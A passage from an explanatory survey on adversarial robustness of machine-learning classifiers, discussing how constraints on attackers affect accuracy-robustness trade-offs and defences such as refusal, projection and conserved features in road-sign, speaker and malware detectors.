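Chandrasekaran and colleagues then restate the theorem with p′ in place of p, so that any classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − γ has robust accuracy of at most p′γ/(1 − p′) against the restricted attacker. They conclude that both accuracies can be close to 99 per cent if k is large enough.

The conclusion is correct, but it does not follow from the restated bound. At k = 9/η² the factor p′/(1 − p′) is about 740, so the upper bound on robust accuracy for a classifier with 99 per cent natural accuracy is about 740 per cent. A bound above 100 per cent allows any robust accuracy, including zero. For example, a classifier that averages only the features the attacker can still change may be over 99 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs and under 1 per cent accurate under attack. The classifier built on the frozen features does show that both accuracies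 can be high, because it achieves p′ on both.

The restated bound is also false for classifiers in general. The original proof relies on the first feature having only two values, so that every conflict with the weak features looks alike. The frozen average can take many values, and some are much stronger evidence than others. If it is far above zero, the label is almost certainly +1. If it is close to zero, it is weak evidence for either label. A classifier that uses only the sign of the average loses this information.

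A counterexample shows how much difference this makes. Let z be the frozen average multiplied by √k, so that its standard deviation is 1. If p′ = 0.99, z lies on average 2.33 from zero on the side of the true label. Suppose the classifier uses the sign of z when z is more than 0.8 from zero, and otherwise uses the average of the changeable weak features. On unaltered inputs, z is more than 0.8 from zero on the wrong side about 0.09 per cent of the time. If there are enough changeable features for their average to be wrong less than once in 1,000 inputs, the total natural error stays below 0.1 per cent. The restated bound would then limit robust accuracy to 9.9 per cent, but the classifier is right under any attack whenever z is more than 0.8 from zero on the correct side, which happens about 94 per cent of the time.

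The correct limit comes from letting the threshold vary. With a threshold of t instead of 0.8, z misleads the classifier on unaltered inputs with probability Φ(−√k η − t), and the classifier survives the attack with probability Φ(√k η − t). Let q be the number for which Φ(−q) = γ. Choosing t to make the natural error equal to γ gives a robust accuracy of

Φ(2√k η − q).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, no classifier that uses only the weak features can do better. For p′ = 0.99, the two limits compare as follows:

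| Natural error γ | Restated bound on robust accuracy | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.99% | 82% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 46% |

The mistake therefore understates the benefit of the invariant. The conflict remains, however, because a designer who insists on one natural error in a million must still accept that the attack succeeds more than half the time. When more features are frozen, the conflict appears only at natural error rates so low that it may no longer matter.

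### A robust classifier that training cannot find

The second construction comes from *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). It describes tasks that have a fast, accurate and robust classifier, but no training program can find it in a reasonable time. One of these tasks combines tools from cryptography and coding theory.

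A pseudo-random function uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute this bit quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can predict the bit for a new string noticeably better than by guessing, even after seeing the bits for many other strings. Pseudo-random functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

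An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some bits have changed. The simplest code writes every bit three times, and the reader takes a majority vote, which repairs one error in each group of three. Degwekar and colleagues use a more powerful code that turns the message into m bits and lets the reader recover the message exactly even if an attacker changes any m/8 of them.

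To produce an input, draw a random string x and compute F(x), where F is the pseudo-random function. For label 0, write F(x) after x. For label 1, write the opposite bit instead. Then encode the result and put the label itself in front:

label 0: 0, Encode(x, F(x))

label 1: 1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x)).

A classifier that reads the first bit is always right on unaltered inputs, and this rule is easy to learn. But an attacker can erase the information by setting the first bit of every input to 0. The classifier must then determine whether the bit after x equals F(x), which amounts to predicting the pseudo-random function, so no efficiently trained classifier does noticeably better than chance. A classifier that has the key can still classify these inputs correctly by ignoring the first bit, decoding the rest, computing F(x) and comparing it with the bit after x.

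Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the attacker as flipping the first bit, but the attacker defeats every trained classifier by erasing it. If the attacker instead flipped the bit in every input, a classifier could learn to reverse the flip.

The invariant requires the altered input to keep the original's first bit. The classifier that reads this bit then has natural and robust accuracy of 100 per cent without needing the key. The invariant raises the size of the smallest successful change against this classifier from one bit to infinity, because no allowed change can fool it.

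In another version, each input begins with three copies of the label bit and the attacker may flip only one, so the majority of the copies still gives the label. An attacker who can flip two can turn both 000 and 111 into 001, and the copies then give no information about the label.

These rules work so easily because the label is in a known place. Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task, which they consider more natural, where the label isn't in a known place. They choose a random linear code, a set of 2ⁿ strings of 8n bits in which adding any two strings bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives another string in the set. Inputs with label 0 come from this set, and inputs with label 1 are strings from the set with every bit flipped. A program can learn to separate unaltered inputs by solving linear equations. Once the attacker adds random errors throughout the string, the problem becomes one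 that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Freezing the first bit does not help here, because that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either label. Freezing almost any set of fewer than n bits does not help either, because their values look random under both labels. If the rule freezes somewhat more than n bits, about an eighth of the input, the classifier can find the label by solving the equations for those bits alone. An invariant can therefore remove the conflict in this task too, but only if it protects much more of the input.

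### Whether real data contain such features

In both constructions, the invariant guarantees the classifier some evidence about the label that the attacker cannot change or can change only slightly. The data are the same with and without the invariant, so the constructions prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on how freely the attacker can change the input. The constructions assume that the data contain strongly predictive features outside the attacker's control, so they do not prove that photographs or network records contain such features.

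The first construction also assumes that every weak feature provides independent evidence. Neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated, so freezing a patch of an image may protect much less information than freezing the same number of independent pixels would. With η = 0.03 and a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of frozen features, the sign of their average would give the correct label at most 62 per cent of the time, however many features the rule froze.

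Tsipras and colleagues found some support for the distinction between dependable and weak features when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. They ranked the pixels by how strongly each correlated with the label, then trained classifiers in the ordinary way on only the highest-ranked ones. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than one produced by adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised its natural accuracy and lowered its robustness, as in the artificial task. But the attacker could still change every pixel. The best pixels were dependable because their correlation with the label was strong relative to the size of the perturbation allowed, so the experiment is not evidence about features the attacker cannot change.

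The easiest way to provide a protected feature would be to add one, such as a number that records a road sign's shape, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues think it is too strong to assume that an attacker has no access to the added feature.

There is also reason to doubt that real tasks present the obstacle in the cryptographic construction. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, would yield a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification did so. Their optimistic interpretation is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to find it that researchers have not yet discovered. If they are right, the invariant in that construction removes an obstacle that image classifiers do not face. However, their proof covers only tasks in which one efficient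 attack defeats every efficiently trained classifier, so robust image classifiers could still be hard to learn in a weaker sense.

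## Does the attacker really have to obey, and is it still the same threat model?

The results so far assume that the attacker obeys the invariant. A real attacker might do so because breaking the invariant may ruin the attack, as when a malware author alters a program so heavily that it stops working, or because the defender may reject or correct inputs that break it. If neither reason applies, the analyst has only assumed a weaker attacker than the one the system will face.

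### One detector in three situations

Suppose the earlier classifier, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, is a malware detector that blocks a program when the score is positive. A piece of ransomware scores 10, and its author can make changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 3. The smallest change that evades the detector has size 2 if the author can alter both features and 3.33 if x₂ must stay fixed, so the attack succeeds without that rule and fails with it.

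Suppose x₂ measures how much of the program's code performs encryption, and the ransomware needs all of that code. The author could evade the detector by removing some of the encryption code, but the program would then do no harm. An author who wants working ransomware has to leave x₂ unchanged, so the attack on the detector fails.

Now suppose x₂ is a number in the file's header, such as the declared size of the program. The author can enter any number without affecting how the program runs. But the defender calculates the true size and blocks every file whose header doesn't match it, so the attack fails again.

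Finally, suppose the defender never checks the header. An analyst who assumes that x₂ stays fixed will calculate a distance of 3.33 and conclude that the detector stops this author. But the author lowers x₁ by 1.2 and x₂ by 1.6, and the ransomware gets through.

The inequality μ(T ∩ I) ≥ μ(T) holds in all three situations, because 3.33 is larger than 2 regardless of why the rule exists. But if nobody checks the header, writing down the rule doesn't make the detector any harder to fool.

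Writing the rule down doesn't improve the detector in the encryption example either. The author could never remove that code, so 3.33 was always the right distance, and the rule only corrects an estimate that was too pessimistic. In other cases, the corrected distance may be infinite. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware, points out that there may be no working variants that evade a detector, in which case no attack program can find one.

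### Rules that are stricter than reality

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) distinguish the rules of a domain, such as the rule that UDP flows carry no TCP flags, from the budget that attackers set for themselves. They argue that inputs that break the domain's rules pose no risk, because a vigilant system could discard them.

Whether the attacker has to obey an invariant depends on how they deliver the input. For example, an attacker who has to send real packets cannot put TCP flags in a UDP flow. If the attacker can instead edit the stored record of the flow, they can add the flags, and the record will reach the classifier unless the defender checks it against the invariant.

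Other rules only approximate what an attacker needs. Sheatsley and colleagues wanted altered attack traffic to remain harmful, but they could not always rebuild the traffic from its features and replay it. So they assumed that an attack remains harmful if every feature stays within the range seen in that class of attack. For floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, the packet rate had to stay between about 0.75 and 1 on a normalised scale. A flood in that range probably still works, but one at 0.7 might work too, and an attacker is free to send it.

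Rules learned from data can be much too strict. Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a list of candidate rules and deletes any that a genuine record breaks. If the list contains only the most specific rules, the remaining rules allow only the training records. An attacker who obeyed them could submit only those records, so any classifier that had learned its training data well would look robust.

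Sheatsley and colleagues avoid this by using the most permissive rules their method can learn. Even these rules may forbid a genuine combination of features that does not appear in the data.

### Forbidding the attacker to touch k features

The same question arises for the artificial task in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues froze k of the weak features but described the attacker as unchanged. The limit on each change is the same, but the set of admissible perturbations is smaller.

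In the earlier example, the rule froze 6,000 of the 10,000 weak features, and a classifier that averaged only the frozen features was right 99 per cent of the time under attack. Against the original attacker, who has the same norm bound but can reverse the mean of every weak feature, the same classifier was right only 1 per cent of the time.

The claim therefore needs a reason why the attacker cannot change those 6,000 features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' best reason is that the protected information can come from a different sensor. Their road-sign system reads a sign's shape from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the rest from a camera. They put stickers on signs made of different materials and scanned them with a commercial LiDAR unit. Even large stickers did not affect the measured shape.

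This is a good answer for an attacker who uses only paint and stickers. The attacker has the same control over the camera image as before, and the system now has a second sensor that those changes do not affect. But the threat model must now also cover that sensor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume a passive attacker and exclude active attacks on the LiDAR because they consider such attacks difficult to mount.

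This answer does not hold for the paper's other application, identifying speakers from recordings. The rule there requires an altered recording to keep the speaker's gender, but the system predicts gender from the same recording the attacker alters. No separate sensor protects the gender information, so the defender has to enforce the rule with a gender classifier that resists attack.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also argue that a sign whose shape has changed significantly is no longer a stop sign. That may settle which label the classifier should give, but a vandal who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping could still saw off the sign's corners.

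### Comparing two systems against one attacker

The inequality compares two attackers against the same classifier. A defender who enforces an invariant adds a check to the system, which changes how the system responds to some inputs. To find out whether the check helps, we have to compare the system with and without it against the same attacker.

Let C be the original classifier and D the whole new system, including the check. Write μ_C(T) and μ_D(T) for the smallest successful change against each when the attacker may use every input in the original set T. For a given input, enforcing the invariant improves robustness without changing the threat model if

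μ_D(T) > μ_C(T).

For a whole data set, D must have higher robust accuracy than C at the same budget. The attacker may again use all of T, may break the rule, and may know exactly how the check works.

If the check is perfect, we can apply the inequality to the new system. Suppose D refuses exactly the inputs in T that break the rule and otherwise gives the same answer as C. If the attacker gains nothing from a refusal, an input defeats D only when it obeys the rule and fools C. Therefore μ_D(T) = μ_C(T ∩ I), which is 3.33 in the header example.

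A slightly imperfect check can lose most of this gain. Suppose the defender allows the header figure to differ from the true one by up to 1, to avoid blocking honest programs with small errors. The author can then lower x₂ by 1 and x₁ by 2, a change of size √5 ≈ 2.24. The check has raised the distance only from 2 to 2.24, but a tester who used only attacks that obey the rule exactly would report 3.33.

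The comparison must also include what happens after a refusal. Blocking a suspicious program defeats its author, but a car that refuses to interpret a suspicious stop sign may still fail to stop, which could be all the attacker wanted. Any unaltered inputs that the check refuses also count against the new system's natural accuracy.

If breaking the rule would ruin the attack, the original set T was too large, and the analyst should replace it with T ∩ I for both the old and new systems. Testing the old system against T and the new one against T ∩ I would credit the new system with protection that both have.

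### Altering a program instead of its features

For malware, it can be difficult to tell which inputs the attacker can produce, because the detector's classifier reads a feature vector that other software computes from the program, not the program itself. For example, DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, records whether an app contains each of a long list of components, such as permissions and web addresses. We write the feature vector of a program z as φ(z).

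A feature-space attack changes the numbers in φ(z) directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program z and thereby its features. For digital images the difference matters little, since an attacker can usually set each pixel to any value. But an attacker who has found a suitable feature vector for a program still has to build a program with those features. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, notes that some feature vectors correspond to no valid program.

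Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four kinds of constraint on an attacker who changes the real object. These constraints bind real attackers for different reasons:

| Constraint | What it requires | Why an attacker would obey |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker uses only changes that their tools can make, such as adding code but not removing it | The attacker has no other tools |
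| Preserved semantics | The altered program still does its malicious work | A program that doesn't work is useless to its author |
| Plausibility | The altered program looks genuine to a person who inspects it | Somebody may inspect it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives routine steps such as the removal of code that never runs | The defender may carry out those steps |

Preserved semantics is the firmest of the four constraints, although it is hard to verify. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count semantics as preserved if the modified program passes a chosen set of tests. Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing constrain the attacker only if the defender inspects or preprocesses the inputs. An attacker's tools can improve, so a limit on available transformations may not last.

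Changing a real program also tends to change more features than the attacker intended. Suppose an attacker wants to add a call to a system function because the detector associates it with harmless apps. The call needs valid parameters and may need supporting code, and these can add further features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the new program's feature vector is x + δ + η.

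For example, suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.5 and the new call has a weight of −2. The call alone would lower the score to −0.5, and the app would pass as harmless. If the supporting code adds features with a total weight of 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the detector still catches the app. Side effects with a negative weight would help the attacker. In general, the attacker cannot calculate the side effects exactly in advance.

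Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding feature constraints. As with the inequality, this follows because every permitted change to the program produces a permitted change to its features. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real object.

The first result is only as reliable as the feature constraints. An analyst who adds a limit that real programs don't have to obey, such as a maximum of 20 changed features, may find no feature-space attack even though a working program could evade the detector.

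### Transplanting harmless code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They trained two detectors on a random two thirds of the apps and attacked malware from the rest. The first, DREBIN, uses a linear classifier. The second, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weight more evenly over the features. They capped each feature's weight in Sec-SVM at 0.25, so lowering a score by 5 would take at least 20 changed features.

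The attacker knew each detector completely. For each of the 500 features most typical of harmless apps, Pierazzi and colleagues searched real harmless apps for up to five pieces of code containing that feature, along with everything the code needed. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, and discarded those that made an app look more malicious overall. To disguise a malicious app, their program chose the pieces that would lower the app's score most and added them until the app passed as harmless.

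The added code sat behind a condition that is always false, so it never ran and the malware behaved as before. They designed the condition so that software examining the code without running it could not easily detect that the condition is always false. Each piece of added code could add at most one new permission, and never one that Android's documentation lists as dangerous. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, although this could not test everything an app might do.

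The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, detected 4,108, so DREBIN missed 10 per cent of unaltered malware and Sec-SVM missed 31 per cent. The attack produced an evasive version of every detected app, for both detectors, except where the software that transplanted the code failed with an error. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000.

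The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade DREBIN, more than 50 on average. Sec-SVM was more robust by that measure, but the extra robustness stopped none of these attacks. Changing the additional features took little extra effort, because one piece of transplanted code can bring many features with it. The altered apps also had similar overall statistics whichever detector they were meant to evade. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with a norm overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. A limit on the number of changed features would have prevented these attacks only if something had forced the attacker to obey it.

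The experiment covers only detectors that examine an app's code without running it. The transplanted code never runs, so this attack would not disguise an app from a detector that monitors the app's behavior as it runs.

Adding code is still a powerful method of attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that padding a program with useless material can alter almost any feature that a detector reads without running the program, and argues that defenders should address this when choosing features. If attackers can add features but not remove them, a defender can also use a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a program gains a feature. A real limit on attackers then improves the system because the designer has built the classifier around it. But a monotonic classifier can also be much less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier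 monotonic detector for Windows malware raised many false alarms and that its detection rate fell by an average of 13 per cent.

Researchers now often attack real programs. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes transplanting code from harmless apps as the most established way to meet the constraints on Android malware. But some recent studies still change only the features. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), the attacker alters malware's feature vectors, within a limit for each feature. The attack's success rates could be too high for real malware, because some altered vectors may not correspond to any working program. They could also be too low, because real malware writers need not respect the limits.

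*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that scores Android detectors separately against feature-space attacks and attacks that alter real apps. In both tracks, the attacker may change up to 100 features of each malicious app. A detector could therefore score well because evading it takes 120 feature changes, even though an attacker who transplants code might make the other 20 with almost no extra effort.

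## How can a defender enforce an invariant?

A deployed system receives only x̃, so a defender can directly test a validity constraint but not a relational invariant, such as the rule that a sign must keep its shape. To enforce a relational invariant, the defender needs a witness, which is a source of information about the original that the attacker's change does not affect.

### Finding a witness for the original

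A defender can use a second sensor to learn a property of the original input. In the road-sign system of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, stickers do not affect the LiDAR reading, so the shape it gives is also the original sign's shape. A defender can also use an earlier observation, such as a picture the car took of the same sign last week. Comparing it with the current picture helps only if the attacker altered the sign in between.

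Sometimes the label determines the property. Every genuine US stop sign has eight sides, so the defender can check whether the measured shape fits the predicted label without knowing what this particular sign looked like before. A prediction of "speed limit" for an octagonal sign indicates an error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues build in this check by sending each image to a classifier that can predict only signs of the measured shape. The check cannot catch an attack that swaps the label for that of another sign of the same shape, and it fails if the attacker can also corrupt the shape measurement.

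The defender needs no witness if the attacker is forced to preserve the invariant. For example, if ransomware must keep its encryption code, then S(x̃) = S(x), and the defender can compute S(x) from the modified program. Two of the methods below, conserved features and standard forms, rely on this constraint. Refusal and projection must also work against attackers who violate the invariant.

### Refusing inputs that break the rule

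The simplest method is to check whether each input satisfies the invariant before classifying it. The system returns the classifier's label if the input passes and refuses to answer if it fails. An attacker who wants a wrong label must then find a change that causes a misclassification and still passes the check. Causing a refusal is easier, because any change that violates the invariant is enough.

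Take the earlier classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and an input that scores 10. Suppose a second sensor, which the attacker cannot affect, also measures x₂, and the system refuses any input for which the two readings differ by more than a tolerance τ. To get a wrong label, the attacker does best to lower x₂ by τ, or by 1.6 if τ is larger, and to make up the rest with x₁. Suppose also that in honest use the readings differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distances below assume that the two readings agreed before the attack:

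| Tolerance τ | Smallest change that gives a wrong label | Smallest change that forces a refusal | Honest inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | Any change to x₂ | Nearly all |
| 0.5 | 2.71 | Just over 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.24 | Just over 1 | 4.6% |
| 1.6 | 2 | Just over 1.6 | 0.14% |

A tolerance of 1.6 accepts almost every honest input, but the attacker then needs a change of only 2, the same as with no check. With a smaller tolerance, the attacker has more trouble getting a wrong label but can force a refusal more easily. Rules that are equations have the same problem. If the system requires a loan applicant's ratio to equal debt divided by income exactly, it refuses the input of an honest applicant who rounds one third to 0.33.

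### How much a refusal option is worth

Published results for classifiers that can refuse to label an input often look much better than results for ordinary classifiers, partly because of how researchers score refusals. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls such a classifier a detector. A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. A refusal therefore counts as an error only when the input is unaltered.

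Tramèr proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier that always answers, at half the distance. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the received input x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any x′ the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′ and is robust up to ε, it must label x′ correctly.

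Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a code writes every bit three times, a reader can detect two changed bits but correct only one.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 could take impractically long, so the construction doesn't give defenders a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and he argues that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images. If he is right, a claim of robust detection at ε deserves as much suspicion as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

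Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 per cent against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Another detector was said to withstand changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, and stronger attacks later broke several detectors completely.

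Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing every input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. However, the detector's natural accuracy may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. Tramèr cites certified results on CIFAR-10 that fit this pattern: a classifier with 39 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector with 37 per cent at 8/255.

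Letting a classifier refuse inputs does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness either. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a budget of 2η makes every highly accurate classifier easy to fool. By the reduction, a budget of 4η makes every highly accurate detector easy to fool. (Tramèr states this result for half the classifier's budget, but his theorem supports it only for twice the classifier's budget.) The reduction does not rule out a robust detector in the cryptographic task in the same way, because such a detector would imply only an inefficient robust classifier, which is already known to exist.

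A check based on an invariant could still genuinely outperform the best published classifiers, because a rule or a second sensor may supply information that the training images lack. But a classifier that always answers could use the same information, so a fair comparison gives it to both systems. The reduction's proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of adjacent pixels under a sticker does not obey it, so the reduction does not apply to systems that reject images with suspicious patches.

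### Moving the input to the nearest valid point

When the detector is a validity check, step 2 of Tramèr's construction searches for a valid input near the received input x̃. A defender can use this search alone, replacing x̃ with the nearest valid input, π(x̃), and classifying that. With this method, called projection, the system never has to refuse an input.

In the example with two sensors, an input is valid if its x₂ agrees with the second sensor's reading. The projection keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with that reading. The attacker can then fool the classifier only by changing x₁, and must change it by 3.33. However, the system now depends entirely on the second sensor for x₂, so an error of 0.5 in its reading shifts the score by 2.

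For the general guarantee, let x be a valid input that the classifier labels correctly, and let r be the distance from x to the nearest valid input that it gets wrong. Suppose the attacker makes a change of size s. Because x is valid and only s away from x̃, the nearest valid input to x̃ is at most s away from it. The triangle inequality gives

‖π(x̃) − x‖ ≤ ‖π(x̃) − x̃‖ + ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ 2s.

If s is less than r/2, then π(x̃) is a valid input less than r away from x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The combined system therefore resists every change smaller than r/2, even if the attacker breaks the rule. This guarantee exceeds the smallest change that fools the original classifier only if obeying the rule would more than double the size of the change an attacker needs.

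No proof can improve on r/2 for every valid set. Suppose 000 and 111 are the only valid strings, so r is 3 bits. If an attacker changes two bits of 000, the system repairs the string to 111 instead of 000.

The guarantee doubles under ℓ2 distance if the valid set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two valid inputs contains only valid inputs. The system then resists every change smaller than r. To see why, suppose first that x, x̃ and π(x̃) are distinct. The triangle they form has an angle of at least 90 degrees at π(x̃). If the angle were smaller, a short step from π(x̃) towards x would reach a point closer to x̃. Convexity makes that point valid, so π(x̃) would not be the nearest valid input to x̃. The side opposite an angle of at least 90 degrees is the longest, so π(x̃) is no farther from x than x̃ is. If the change is smaller than r, π(x̃) therefore cannot be a valid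 input that the classifier gets wrong. If two of the three points coincide, the same conclusion is immediate.

Upper and lower limits on single features produce a convex set, as do linear inequalities between features. The loan rule produces a non-convex set, because the average of two applications that satisfy it usually has the wrong ratio. Network rules that begin with "if the protocol is UDP" also produce non-convex sets, so a defender needs a program that searches for a nearby record satisfying all the rules.

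Even if the valid inputs form a convex set, replacing an input with the nearest valid one can increase the perturbation under some norms. Suppose the valid inputs are the points (t, 0) and the attacker moves (0, 0) to (1, 1), a change of size 1 under ℓ∞. Every point from (0, 0) to (2, 0) is then a nearest valid input, at distance 1 from (1, 1). If the system chooses (2, 0), the result is 2 away from the original input, twice as far as the attacker moved it.

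### Projection onto realistic images

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the r/2 bound for images under any norm. The valid set contains every image that a particular generative model can produce, and the system classifies whichever of these images is closest to the input. Such a set is rarely convex, so the stronger guarantee usually isn't available.

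They also measured how large a change fools ordinary networks when the altered image must be one the generative model can produce, and when it can be anything. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives each change as a percentage of the average length of an image vector, at the level below which a quarter of the images fall. The last column is half the third, which is what the theorem would guarantee after projection if the attack program had found the true minimum:

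| Network | Data | Realistic images only | Any image | Half the realistic figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | SVHN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| ResNet-101 | SVHN | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.023 | 0.24 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

For ResNet-101, projection would guarantee a distance only about a tenth greater than the network already withstands. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, it would multiply the distance by nearly 15, but only to 0.3 per cent of an image's length. The attack program may have missed smaller realistic changes, which would make the true guarantee lower.

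Another difficulty is that the generative model cannot reproduce real photographs exactly. Suppose a photograph is h away from the nearest image the model can produce, and the search finds an image that is e farther away than the nearest one. The same argument guarantees protection only against changes smaller than (r − h − e)/2. If r is 0.59 per cent of an image's length, even a small error in reproducing the photograph leaves no guarantee.

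Projection can do much better than the bound when attacks leave the valid set at a right angle, as they did in Stutz and colleagues' experiment with letters. Projection would usually have restored the original letter in that experiment, but only because the researchers knew exactly how to draw every valid letter.

### Relying on features the attacker has to keep

Malware authors can break many rules about what a normal file looks like, but their files still have to do harm. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the malware from working. They looked for such features in malicious PDF files, many of which carry a script that runs on the victim's computer.

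Two of the detectors Tong and colleagues studied, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a file contains. A structural path is the chain of references that leads to an object in the file, such as a script that runs when somebody opens the file. The researchers' automatic procedure for finding conserved features identified 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961.

Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues selected eight features for SL2013 by how well they separated malicious from harmless files, only three were conserved. Some features predict well only because malware writers are careless. For example, many leave out the document's author, which they could easily add. Conversely, a conserved feature may predict poorly because it is common in harmless files too.

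Tong and colleagues tested the detectors with EvadeML, an attack program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF. EvadeML runs the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to confirm that they still behave maliciously. The researchers measured the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML could not get past a detector.

A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but it detected ordinary malware poorly. With the threshold set to flag 4 per cent of harmless files, it missed 11 per cent of unaltered malicious ones.

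Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and changed the training instead. They repeatedly attacked the detector's feature vectors, added the successful attacks to the training data and trained again, but did not let the simulated attacker change the conserved features. The table compares this with other ways of training:

| Training | SL2013: files EvadeML failed to disguise | Hidost: files EvadeML failed to disguise |
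|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacker can change any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacker cannot change conserved features | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacker cannot change JavaScript features | 100% | 53% |
| EvadeML's own altered files | 96% | 98% |

Training against a weaker attacker produces a stronger detector, probably because an attacker who can change any feature sometimes deletes the path to the malicious script. The detector then has to learn to label a harmless file's vector "malicious", and it learns to give less weight to the features that real attackers must keep. Freezing the conserved features also improved the detectors' performance on unaltered files compared with the unrestricted version. The results depend heavily on the choice of features. In the JavaScript row, an expert's obvious choice worked perfectly for SL2013 but poorly for Hidost.

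Training on EvadeML's files gave little protection against other attacks. MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, succeeded every time against most of the detectors trained this way. The detectors trained with frozen conserved features resisted it on every file.

Still, malware may have to keep a property that the detector can no longer measure. The PDF format lets an author write a name such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal codes, and a widely used reimplementation of a third detector, PDFRate, did not decode them. Malicious files that used these codes still contained their scripts, but a version of PDFRate that relied only on conserved features caught none of them. The version trained with those features frozen caught 98 per cent, presumably because it also used other features.

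Later work suggests that defenders cannot build a malware detector from unchangeable features alone, because attackers can alter almost every feature. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* therefore recommends monotonic classifiers, and proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of the features. Its proposed system, ERDALT, learns that processing and the monotonic classifier together, so the designer does not have to find the right features by hand.

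*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) instead looks for features that the detector should not rely on. Its method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find changes to malware that evade the detector. It then removes the detector's reliance on the brittle features involved. On the machine-learning module of a commercial antivirus, this gave near-perfect robustness without making the module worse on unaltered programs. However, the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only attackers whose possible changes the defender has specified.

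### Mapping equivalent inputs to one standard form

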